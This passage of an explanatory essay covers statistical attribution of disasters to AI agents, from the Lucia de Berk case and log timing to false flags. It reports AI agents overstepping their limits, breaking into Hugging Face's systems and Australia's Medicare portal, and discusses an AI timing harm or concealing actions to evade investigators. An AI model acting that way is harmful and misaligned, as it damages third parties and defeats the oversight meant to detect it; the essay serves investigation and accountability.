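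*Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) reworks the data behind that figure. On three wards at two hospitals, 27 incidents occurred in 1,734 shifts, and 14 of the 27 fell in de Berk's 201 shifts. H. Elffers, a law psychologist who advised the court, calculated a *p-value* for each ward and multiplied the three together. Each p-value was the probability of at least as many incidents occurring in her shifts by chance as were recorded on that ward.

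P-values cannot be combined by multiplying them. Uninformative evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, but its p-value is almost always below 1 and makes the product smaller. A nurse with an ordinary p-value of 0.5 on each of 20 wards would have a product of about one in a million. Gill and colleagues point out that this method makes a nurse who works at several hospitals more likely to be accused than one who works at only one.

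| Method | Chance of at least 14 incidents |
|---|---|
| Separate wards, p-values multiplied | 1 in 342 million |
| All wards combined | 1 in 3.8 million |
| All wards combined, nurses' incident rates allowed to differ | 1 in 49 |

The last row drops Elffers' assumption that every nurse has the same chance of an incident on every shift, and assumes instead that nurses' rates follow an exponential distribution. With an average of 3.13 incidents per nurse in 201 shifts, the chance of 14 or more is then (3.13/4.13)^14, or 0.021. Rates could differ because some nurses call a doctor sooner than others, but the result depends heavily on how much they differ. An exponential distribution implies that in two-thirds of all pairs of nurses, one has at least twice the other's rate. Gill and colleagues had no measurements to confirm this spread and called for research on it.

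The data were also unreliable. Investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts and relied heavily on the memories of people who knew what they were looking for. Several medical experts classified incidents as suspicious explicitly because she had been present, according to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021). Elffers also assumed that the eight incidents on the children's ward were far more than normal. There had been none the year before, but more than eight the year before that. The investigators did not know about those earlier incidents because the ward had a different name then and the hospital's director did not tell them.

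A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

### Clusters of deaths and blind searches

The case was one of several behind *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for Britain's Royal Statistical Society on how to investigate clusters of deaths. The report estimates that the chance of de Berk's figures arising by coincidence may have been as high as 1 in 25. It also shows how easily clusters arise. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance of eight or more on a particular day is below 1%, but the chance that at least one day has eight or more is over 93%.

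A rise in deaths can also have causes other than chance or murder. When deaths rose on a newborn ward in England, staff suspected foul play until a statistician worked out when the rise began and a doctor recognised the date as the day the ward had changed its supplier of milk formula. Green and colleagues also note that in one hospital, most deaths came in the morning, when most nurses were on duty. A full-time nurse there would typically see more deaths at work than occurred in her absence, without having caused any. AI agents could look guilty for the same reason if companies run most of them when systems are busiest.

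The most useful extra evidence is of a different kind from the cluster. Colleagues of the English doctor Harold Shipman noticed that unusually many of his patients were dying, but a first police investigation did not find enough evidence to charge him. Police later found altered wills and falsified medical records, and a court convicted him of 15 murders. Chance could explain the deaths but not the altered wills. For an AI suspect, the equivalent might be a record of a harmful command, which would add much more than another odd event from the same launch week.

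The analyst should list all the signals before anyone starts searching, to avoid selecting them after seeing the results. The definition of each signal should be precise enough that two people would agree on whether it was present. The final report should state how many listed signals did not appear.

The person who searches should not know the date of the disaster. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which forensic pathologists read a hypothetical case of a child's death. The pathologists were more likely to call it homicide if the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if the child was white and in a grandmother's care. An engineer who knows that a disaster followed may likewise be quicker to call an agent's behaviour odd. Green and colleagues recommend that a lead investigator know the whole case but withhold irrelevant details from specialists. A toxicologist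 testing a patient's blood, for instance, does not need to know whether the suspect had access to the patient.

For an AI disaster, the lead investigator could give the searcher 50 dates from similar seasons and weekdays, one of them the date of the disaster. The searcher would check each date for every signal on the list, using only records that nobody could have written or changed in response to the disaster. This also deals with dependence, because the analyst counts how often the signals appear together instead of multiplying. If all three signals from the phone example appear together on 11 of the 49 other dates, their joint probability without AI involvement is about 22%, and the ratio is 0.61/0.22, or 2.7. With so few dates, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 5. The method also assumes that nobody planted the signals.

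### Long products in the Covid debate

Analysts who multiply many likelihood ratios can reach enormously different results. Rootclaim, a project founded by Saar Wilf, estimates the probability of disputed claims by multiplying *Bayes factors*, which are essentially likelihood ratios. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes Rootclaim's analysis of whether Vladimir Putin has cancer. The analysis starts from the 14.32% of Russian men in their sixties who have the disease and adjusts for his healthy habits. It then divides by 4 because he has not disappeared from public view for long periods, divides by 2 because he has kept his hair, and multiplies by 6 because his face has become more swollen. Cancer treatment can cause both hair loss and a swollen face, so those two factors may not be independent.

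Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions, and Peter Miller, a programmer, accepted the bet on the origin of Covid. Wilf argued that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Miller argued that it had come from animals at a market. Each side multiplied the odds from separate pieces of evidence, and their results differed by many orders of magnitude and favored opposite conclusions. Some of that gap was not serious; Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* later accepted that Miller's most extreme odds were "100% trolling".

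The two judges sided with Miller. Wilf complained in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024) that his side had avoided extreme probabilities while Miller had used them, and that judges who could not decide a point had settled on some average. Wilf had just lost the bet and had reason to fault the judging, but averaging does reward exaggeration. If one side claims 10 to 1 for a hypothesis and the other claims 100,000 to 1 against it, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 100 to 1 against.

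The debaters also disagreed about whether some of the evidence was independent. Miller pointed out that the first confirmed patient was a vendor at the market, that about half of the first 40 patients had links to it, and that both early strains of the virus appeared close by. Wilf replied that doctors had looked for patients with links to the market. If so, one decision about whom to test could explain several of these facts, and multiplying their Bayes factors would count that decision repeatedly. Miller answered that the deliberate search began only on 30 December, after the earliest cases. The size of the combined Bayes factor depends on whether the search shaped the early evidence.

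Before accepting the bet, Miller had estimated a 20% chance that any one judge would vote for the laboratory. He reasoned that if the votes were uncorrelated, the chance of losing both was 20% squared, or 4%. But both judges would hear the same arguments, so the true risk was probably between 4% and 20%.

Another analysis of Covid's origin, separate from the debate, multiplied factors of 2.3, 20, 27 and 12 to get odds of about 14,900 to 1 in favour of a laboratory leak. If each factor were three times too high, the correct odds would be about 184 to 1. The statistician Andrew Gelman, asked what he thought of the analysis, answered "I don't know" in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025). He thought the main difficulty was estimating how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis, rather than setting the prior odds.

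I. J. Good suggested representing each uncertain weight as a normal distribution, which makes the uncertainty of the total easy to calculate. Suppose an analyst has five signals, each worth 4 decibans with a standard deviation of 3. The total is 20 decibans, a likelihood ratio of 100. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 6.7 decibans, and the ratios within one standard deviation run from about 21 to 470. If a single mistaken assumption, such as one about how often launches cause trouble, shifts all five weights equally, the standard deviation is 15 decibans and the range is about 3 to 3,200.

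## Matching agent logs to the disaster second by second

Release dates are weak evidence because releases are frequent and the windows after them last for days. An agent's log can narrow the window to seconds. Suppose an agent sends 50 commands of a particular kind to a company's servers each day, and a server fails within two seconds after one of them. The two-second windows after those commands cover 100 of the day's 86,400 seconds, or about 0.12%, so the likelihood ratio can reach about 860, compared with a limit of about 1.4 for a disaster within seven days of some release in 2026.

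A ratio of 860 turns prior odds of 1 to 100 into a probability of about 90%, but it turns prior odds of 1 to 10,000 into a probability of only about 8%.

### What a match is worth

The chance of an accidental match depends on which commands count and how many the agent sent around the time of the failure.

| Commands that count | Window | Chance of a match | Highest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
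| 50 of one kind, spread over the day | 2 seconds | 0.12% | 860 |
| The same 50, all sent in the hour of the failure | 2 seconds | 2.7% | 37 |
| The same 50, spread over the day | 1 minute | 3.4% | 29 |
| 5,000 of any kind, spread over the day | 2 seconds | 11% | 9 |
| 50 spread over the day and 20 servers, counting only those sent to the server that failed | 2 seconds | 0.006% | 17,000 |

Agents often work in bursts, so an analyst who uses the daily average can overstate the ratio more than twentyfold. The last row shows why it helps to know where each command went. If the agent divides its commands equally among 20 servers, each server receives only two or three a day.

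*Log coupling* is a close, repeated match between recorded agent actions and recorded failures, usually within seconds. If a second failure also follows a command within two seconds, and the two matches are independent, the upper limit on the likelihood ratio rises from 860 to 860 × 860, or about 740,000. Failures that do not follow a command this closely lower the ratio. Suppose three servers fail, two of them within two seconds of a command, and the analyst expects 60% of agent-caused failures to come that quickly. Each match has a ratio of about 520 and the miss has a ratio of 0.4, so the combined ratio is 520 × 520 × 0.4, or a little over 100,000.

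Multiplying the likelihood ratios of separate matches is valid only if the matches are conditionally independent, and a shared schedule breaks that condition. Suppose the agent starts work on the hour, and so does a backup program that can also crash the servers. If the agent did not cause the failures, the analyst estimates a 5% chance that the backup did. A failure would match a command 95% of the time if the agent caused it and 90% of the time if the backup did. One match then has a likelihood ratio of about 21, but the combined ratio is only 22 for two matches and 34 for ten. If the analyst checks the schedules and rules out the backup, a single match has a ratio of about 820, far higher than ten matches give without that check.

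### Building a common timeline

An investigator needs logs from both the agent and the failed system. The agent's log should show what started the agent, what it received and what it did. The failed system's log should show when commands arrived, what they changed and when the first abnormal readings appeared. Network equipment between the two may hold a third record. Many systems overwrite old entries, so the investigator should copy all these logs before analysing them.

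The next job is to correct the clocks. A message and its reply give four times: when the agent's machine sent the message (t1), when the server received it (t2), when the server replied (t3) and when the reply arrived (t4). If the message and the reply took equally long to travel,

server clock error = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

Here "error" means how far the server's clock is ahead of the agent's. Suppose the agent's machine sends a message at 12:00:00.00 by its own clock and gets the reply at 12:00:00.25. The server's clock records the message arriving at 12:00:03.12 and the reply leaving at 12:00:03.13. The server's time is 3.12 seconds later than the agent's for the message and 2.88 seconds later for the reply, and averaging the two gives an estimate of 3.00 seconds. The two journeys took 0.24 seconds in total, so if they were unequal, the estimate could be wrong by up to 0.12 seconds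 in either direction.

That correction can reverse the order of events. Suppose the agent's log shows a command at 14:05:09.5 and the server's log shows a failure at 14:05:11.0, seemingly 1.5 seconds later. On the agent's clock, the failure happened at 14:05:08.0, 1.5 seconds before the command. Clocks also drift, and one that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains 1.7 seconds a day, so the investigator needs messages from close to the time of the failure.

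Some systems attach an identifier, called a trace ID, to each request and record it wherever the request goes. An investigator can then match a command sent by one machine to its arrival at another, even if their clocks disagree. *CUSTOS* (2026), a design for security records, keeps trace IDs together with each machine's original timestamps, so investigators can still see where the order of events is uncertain.

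After establishing the order of events, the investigator matches each action to an effect. Before looking at the failure, somebody who knows the system should write down what each kind of command changes. A command that alters a database's permissions could explain refused logins a second later, but not an overheated transformer. The investigator should also check whether the agent had sent the same command before without causing harm. If it had done so 1,500 times, something else must have been different on the day of the failure, such as a new software version or an unusually full disk.

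Damage that increases with the agent's activity is further evidence that the agent caused it. If the agent is overloading a server, errors should increase as the agent sends more requests. On 4 July 2026, a server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's research agents became unavailable, and OpenAI attributes the outage to sustained heavy activity by the agents. A record of the server slowing down as their requests increased would support this better than the time of the outage alone. The investigator would still have to check whether other users had become busier at the same time.

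Finally, the investigator checks whether the failures stop when the agent stops. If errors have been occurring six times an hour, an hour without any has a 0.25% chance of happening by luck, assuming a constant rate. But engineers tend to switch an agent off when errors are at their worst, and errors often decline from a peak anyway. The engineers may also restart the server at the same time, which could fix the problem by itself.

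A controlled test on a copy of the system avoids both problems. The investigator divides five hours into ten half-hours and randomly picks five for the agent to run. If errors occur in all five of those half-hours and in none of the others, the probability of that match arising by chance is 1 in 252.

### How a close match can mislead

If the clock error is larger than the lag, the logs can't establish whether the command or the disaster came first. If the agent's clock could be off by five seconds in either direction, a true lag of zero to two seconds could appear in the logs as anything from minus five to plus seven seconds. The window grows from two seconds to 12, and the highest ratio for 50 commands a day falls from 860 to about 140. A slow logging program can have a similar effect if it records when it wrote an entry instead of when the event happened.

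A command just before a visible failure may also be an attempt to repair an earlier fault, since companies use agents to monitor and repair their systems. Suppose a disk starts returning errors at 03:00:00, an agent restarts the database at 03:00:04, and customers lose service at 03:00:05. Someone who dates the failure from the loss of service will blame the restart. The restart may have made matters worse, but the agent did not cause the original fault. The investigator should therefore date the failure from the first abnormal reading and check the agent's log for what prompted the command. An alarm about the disk would show that the fault came before the agent acted.

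A single alarm can trigger both the agent and a second program, and the second program may do the damage. Engineers can check this on a test system by delaying one of them by seven minutes. The agent is the more likely cause if the failures still occur when its commands run. If they occur when the other program runs instead, the agent's commands coincided with the failures only because of scheduling.

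Missing entries make it harder to rule out an agent as the cause. If the log is complete and 95% of agent-caused failures would match a command, the absence of a match has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05. If a random tenth of the commands are missing, the ratio is about 0.15. Losses are rarely random, because a machine that crashes may not save its last few seconds of activity, which matter most. If crashes erase the relevant entry half the time, the ratio is 0.53, and the absence of a match is only weak evidence against the agent's involvement. Someone may also have deliberately altered or removed entries.

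### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Both companies had extensive records, but for several days neither knew that the records concerned the same event.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise part of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without naming a culprit |
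| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems |
| 20 July | The companies compare records, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the connection |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

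Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described more than 17,000 recorded events. The company used them to reconstruct the attacker's actions and recognise an autonomous agent system, but could not identify the model behind it from them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that five days passed before the public learned who was responsible.

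Release dates would have been a misleading guide to which models were involved. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, so all three would have looked suspicious. GPT-5.6 Sol did take part, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

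Matching times to the second would not have been enough either, because both sides recorded so much activity. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a reconstruction by Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds. In roughly the same period, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, or about one every six seconds. If the agents had sent these at random times, about 80% of the actions in the reconstruction would still have come within ten seconds after a message. A match would therefore have a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.25.

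Three other matches linked the companies' records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

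The credentials alone did not prove that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because they had been exposed on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them. OpenAI wrote that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. The storage account was not entirely separate evidence, because a credential for it had also been exposed, and an outsider who got in could have copied the files. The server name is harder to explain without OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI judged a connection likely that day, and its August report treats it as established.

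Later work connected the agents' actions more directly with their effects. Hugging Face recovered the agent's logs from an outside computing service the agent had used during the attack, and matched actions in them to entries in its own platform logs. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although the transcripts had gaps and captured only a little over 90% of it.

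Even these transcripts had only approximate start and end times, with no exact times for individual actions. OpenAI said that recovering these was not feasible in the time available, so the researchers reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI did retrieve. If the method gave the wrong time for 10% of actions, there would still be a 12% chance that this check would find no errors.

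The independent review also had limits. OpenAI defined its scope and supplied the data, and the researchers spent only six days at OpenAI. They left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report and could not exclude a small contribution from other models. These limits make the details of the attack less certain, but they give little reason to doubt that OpenAI's agents carried it out, because Hugging Face's separate records also support that conclusion.

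Some details did change. The Record pointed out that the companies first described different routes into Hugging Face, with OpenAI emphasising stolen credentials and Hugging Face a malicious dataset. OpenAI's August report includes both. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face also corrected what it had said about third parties. An unknown party had set up an outside program that used the name of CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, but differed from the original. A name in a log is therefore not proof of who ran the program.

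### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. Investigators had time-stamped records of orders and trades, but experts still disagree about the cause.

In a joint report that September, the two federal regulators responsible, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, emphasised a selling program that a mutual fund company had started at 2:32 p.m. The program was set up to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, when traders were already nervous. It aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast-trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell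 faster. Its orders were therefore a reaction to the market's behaviour and possibly also a cause of it, so a close match in time could not show how much of each they were.

The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28, and prices soon began to recover. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall, and it sold the other 40,000 afterwards. The exchange's owner, CME Group, cited this continued selling as evidence against the regulators' explanation, and added that the program had made up less than 9% of trading while it ran. But selling that starts a collapse may not be enough to prevent a recovery, particularly if buyers return after a pause.

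In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the same market by placing large orders he meant to cancel. Regulators said he had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. According to prosecutors, he had switched off his main program a few minutes before prices reached their lowest point. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but his plea does not establish whether the crash would have happened without him. The economist Eric Aldrich, the law professor Joseph Grundfest and the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin later concluded that his orders were very unlikely to have caused it.

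The dispute over the flash crash is about the but-for test, which asks whether the crash would have happened without a given seller. Timestamps show who sold what and when, but not what thousands of other traders would have done if that seller had stayed out. In the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators could trace a particular command to the change it made on a particular machine. A market price depends on everyone's orders at once, and the load on a power grid depends on everyone's electricity use, so a disaster involving several interacting agents could resemble the flash crash more than the Hugging Face intrusion.

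### What AI forensics says to record

Good logging has to be in place before the disaster. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and the companies using their agents keep complete records of inputs and outputs, including the agent's written reasoning and the results its tools return. Each record should carry a timestamp and identifiers for the session and the model. The paper also recommends recording changes to the system and each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

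A log may *cover* an action without recording enough to reconstruct what happened. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. An investigator could use such an entry to calculate a lag, but not to tell a harmless search from a command to delete everything.

Other proposals would help detect the errors described above. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) calls for a record of where an agent's outside information came from, which could show whether an alarm prompted a command. It also calls for a tamper-resistant record of changes to the agent's memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would make whoever runs the software coordinating several agents responsible for keeping the agents' records consistent, including across companies.

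Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the traces an agent leaves on a computer. They installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, on a virtual computer and compared copies of the disk from before and after each task it was given. The richest source was the session transcript, which records conversations, reasoning and tool use. OpenClaw also keeps a separate log of scheduled tasks, which can help show whether a timer started an action, but it writes some runtime logs to a temporary folder, where they may not last long.

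Gruber and Hilgert also found that reconstruction is limited because an agent can take different actions when given the same input again. Rerunning an agent is therefore a weaker test than rerunning ordinary software. If an agent would delete a database in 5% of identical situations, there is a 36% chance that 20 reruns would all be harmless, so failing to reproduce the harm does not rule out the agent as the cause.

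Logs may also be deleted before anyone looks for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for nothing to be stored. OpenAI found its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal 54 days after it happened, so under a 30-day limit the agent's inputs and outputs would already have been deleted. *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives a minimum of six months for logs, which would cover most fast failures but not a hidden fault that takes a year to cause harm.

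The people who most need the evidence often cannot get it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the assistant's model can inspect the model's training data and reach a conclusion with high confidence. The firm has logs but not the model, and reaches medium confidence. An outside regulator sees mainly the assistant's outputs and reaches low confidence, partly because the model has changed since the incident.

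Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties each observed behaviour to the exact model version and settings that produced it. They also set out an order for collecting evidence, starting with what disappears fastest. The contents of a processor's working memory may last only for a single request, and the full text given to the model is usually lost just as quickly unless someone has logged it. Weights and training data last much longer, but usually stay with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their procedure on a range of real investigations.

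METR has called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data after the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because the company had already deactivated it and encrypted the files.

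## When the timing may have been arranged

The likelihood ratios so far assume that nobody chose when the disaster would happen. But an AI that causes harm might time it to hide its involvement. Controlled tests have shown that some AI systems can conceal their actions or act after a delay, so this possibility deserves some probability. People might also time a disaster to follow an AI event so that the AI gets blamed, or blame an AI for their own failure. In either case, the likelihood ratio depends on what the actor wants and knows, as well as on how fast the harm develops.

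### Three explanations for one coincidence

Suppose a power grid fails two hours after the widely advertised launch of an AI agent that the grid's operator uses. Before considering the timing, an analyst assigns a 98.8% probability to an accident without AI, 1% to a failure caused by the AI, and 0.2% to a failure caused by people who wanted to frame the AI. The analyst expects timing this striking in 1% of accidents, 30% of failures caused by the AI, and 90% of frame-ups, which work only if people notice the coincidence.

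| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance of such timing | Product | Final probability | Final probability if the AI is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.988 | 0.01 | 0.00988 | 67% | 81% |
| AI | 0.010 | 0.30 | 0.00300 | 20% | 4% |
| Framing | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.00180 | 12% | 15% |

The last column assumes an AI that tries to avoid suspicion, so that only 5% of the failures it causes have such striking timing. The product for the AI explanation falls to 0.0005, and its final probability falls to about 4%. Framing was initially one-fifth as probable as the AI explanation and is now more than three times as probable. If fewer than 1% of the failures the AI caused had such timing, the coincidence would be evidence that it did not cause this one.

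An analyst who does not know whether the AI is careful can take a weighted average of the two figures. If there is a 30% chance that the AI is careful, the probability of such timing is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.225, and the final probability that the AI was responsible is 16%.

The lack of a striking coincidence is only weak evidence that a careful AI didn't cause a failure. It lowers the probability that a careless AI was responsible from 1% to about 0.7%, but the probability for a careful AI stays at almost 1%. Stuxnet, a program people wrote to sabotage Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, did its damage without any revealing coincidence. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), it made centrifuges malfunction over more than a year, and the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage.

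### Who could have known the date

Anyone can wait for a public launch and cause a failure two hours later, but few people know when a company will connect an agent to a private system. If the grid had failed just after a private connection, an outsider could have matched the timing only by luck. The chance of seeing such timing if someone were framing the AI would fall from 90% to about 1%. That would lower the final probability of framing to about 0.2% and raise the probability that the AI was responsible from 20% to 23%. An employee who knew the schedule would still be a suspect.

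Someone could also time the AI event rather than the disaster. A manager who knows that a system is about to fail could connect an agent to it first and then blame the agent for the failure. The analyst should therefore find out who chose the connection date and whether faults were already increasing in the days before it.

### A theory that fits every date

The hypothesis that an AI chose when to cause a disaster cannot make every date more likely than chance does, because the probabilities of all the possible dates must add up to 100%. Analysts who overlook this can see any date as fitting the hypothesis, even one in a quiet week long after a release, because the AI might seem to have waited.

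In the 2026 calendar, 69% of days fell within seven days of a release, and the other 31% were quiet. If a careful AI always waited for a quiet day, a disaster on such a day would have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.31, or 3.2, and a disaster on any other day would rule that AI out. If the AI were equally likely to choose either kind of day, the ratios would be 1.6 for quiet days and 0.72 for the others. If it ignored releases when choosing a day, both ratios would be 1.

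The average ratio, weighted by how often each kind of day occurs without AI involvement, is 1 in all three cases. Anyone who claims that an AI arranged the timing should therefore state which dates would count against that claim. If no date would, the case against the AI needs other evidence.

### The Olympic Destroyer false flag

A *false flag* is an attack disguised as someone else's. On 9 February 2018, a malicious program later named Olympic Destroyer struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) reports that the program temporarily paralysed computer systems before the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors.

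The timing strongly suggested a deliberate attack but did little to identify who was responsible, because any enemy of the Games might choose the opening ceremony. Investigators therefore looked for clues in the code, but these conflicted. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at the security company Intezer found links to China, while Kaspersky found signs of both North Korean and Russian groups. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned that so many unrelated similarities might point to a false flag.

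The most persuasive clue was a *Rich header*, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to a file, listing the tools used to build it. The header in Olympic Destroyer's data-wiping component exactly matched one from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Security Affairs reported that Kaspersky found no other file, harmless or malicious, with the same pattern.

But the header did not fit the file that contained it. Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header*, by Kaspersky's researchers, explains that the header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft toolset. The file referred to a component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and its start-up code matched the 2010 version. The researchers concluded that someone had deliberately copied the header from a Lazarus file. Another discrepancy was that the North Korean attacks had used passwords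 of more than 30 characters, whereas Olympic Destroyer used "123", as Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) noted.

A second copy of the program supported this conclusion. Someone in France uploaded it to a public scanning service at 13:46 on the day of the attack. Its header appeared genuine, and it lacked the usual 60-minute delay before shutting a computer down. The time recorded inside the file showed that the attackers had built it at 10:42, after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang at about 9:00 GMT. Kaspersky's researchers inferred that the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header.

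The upload time is more reliable than the build time. Whoever builds a program can put any build time in the file, so 10:42 might be false, and Securelist used it only with the caution "if true". The scanning service recorded the upload time, so the attackers could not have changed it without tampering with another organisation's records. The upload proves that the second copy existed by 13:46, but not that it was built after the attack.

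A Kaspersky researcher told reporters that he was certain the attackers had planted the fingerprint but did not know who they were, according to SBS. In October 2020 the U.S. Department of Justice charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. The indictment alleges that they wrote the code to look like the work of Lazarus, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. Britain also publicly blamed Russia that month. The charges are not a finding of guilt, but the forged header is strong evidence of a frame-up, whoever was responsible.

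The case also shows why possible forgery limits the value of even a perfect match. Suppose half of all Lazarus programs have this header, and one in a million programs from other groups has it by accident. If accident were the only other explanation, the likelihood ratio for Lazarus would be 500,000. But if one in 200 other attackers would copy the header, the ratio is only 0.5/0.005, or 100.

The same limit applies to agent logs. The limit of about 740,000 for two matches within two seconds assumed that nobody had tampered with the records. If the chance that someone forged both matches to frame the agent is 1 in 500, the ratio cannot exceed 500. More matches in the same log would not raise that limit, because a forger could produce ten as easily as two.

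### Research on attribution and blame

Investigators of cyberattacks have long had to judge evidence that a suspect may have planted. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a process of gradually reducing uncertainty at three levels. Technical specialists establish how the attack worked, other analysts combine their findings with wider intelligence, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the first level to the last, so a conclusion about motive can be uncertain even when a log records the exact time of an event.

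Rid and Buchanan give timing as an example of evidence that is easy to fake but widely used. When the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, the indictment showed that their systems had been active during Shanghai office hours and inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Anyone who wanted to imitate them could have kept the same hours. Attackers can also change the times in log files, though few do so because it takes effort. Rid and Buchanan advise senior officials to test competing explanations, and to have a separate team repeat the analysis if enough is at stake.

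A coincidence can mislead investigators even when nobody arranged it. In 1998, the US Department of Defense discovered intruders in its networks while the US was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators first blamed Iraq. According to Baliga and colleagues, the US even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

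The mathematical model in that paper has several potential attackers and a defender who sees only an imperfect signal of who attacked. The defender calculates how likely each suspect is to be responsible as in the power grid table, with false alarms in place of accidents. If the AI's prior probability in that table doubles to 2%, its final probability rises from 20% to 34% and the probability of framing falls from 12% to 10%, even though nothing has changed about the people who might frame it.

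In Baliga and colleagues' model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, so they attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues also consider an attacker that can imitate others. Other things being equal, it more often imitates attackers that are more aggressive or easier to detect, identify or copy. Alexander Wolitzky, a co-author, told MIT News that focusing on the most likely culprits "could be a big mistake".

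By that reasoning, an AI becomes a more attractive target for framing after it has caused a well-publicised incident. The Hugging Face intrusion was a good reason to raise the prior probability that an agent had caused a later attack, and also the prior probability that someone had imitated an agent. If both prior probabilities in the grid example double, the final probability is 31% that the AI was responsible and 19% that it was framed.

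Better evidence can also lead to more attacks. In one example from the paper, American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean attackers use, but they can find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When they do not find it, they become less willing to retaliate, so the probability that North Korea attacks when it has the chance rises from 1/4 to 1/3. A distinctive trace that an AI agent usually leaves could cause a similar problem if investigators treated its absence as proof of innocence.

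Publicly blaming a suspect is a separate decision from working out who is guilty. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, model a victim who does not know whether blame would hurt the attacker. The victim gains g if it does and loses C if it does not, and staying silent costs n. Blame is worthwhile if the probability that it would hurt the attacker exceeds

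(C − n) / (g + C)

With C = 10, g = 5 and n = 2, the threshold is 53%. If public anger raises n, the penalty for staying silent, to 8, the threshold drops to 13%. A government or company under pressure may therefore name a culprit on much weaker grounds, so its accusation is weaker evidence of guilt. The model does not cover victims who knowingly blame an innocent party.

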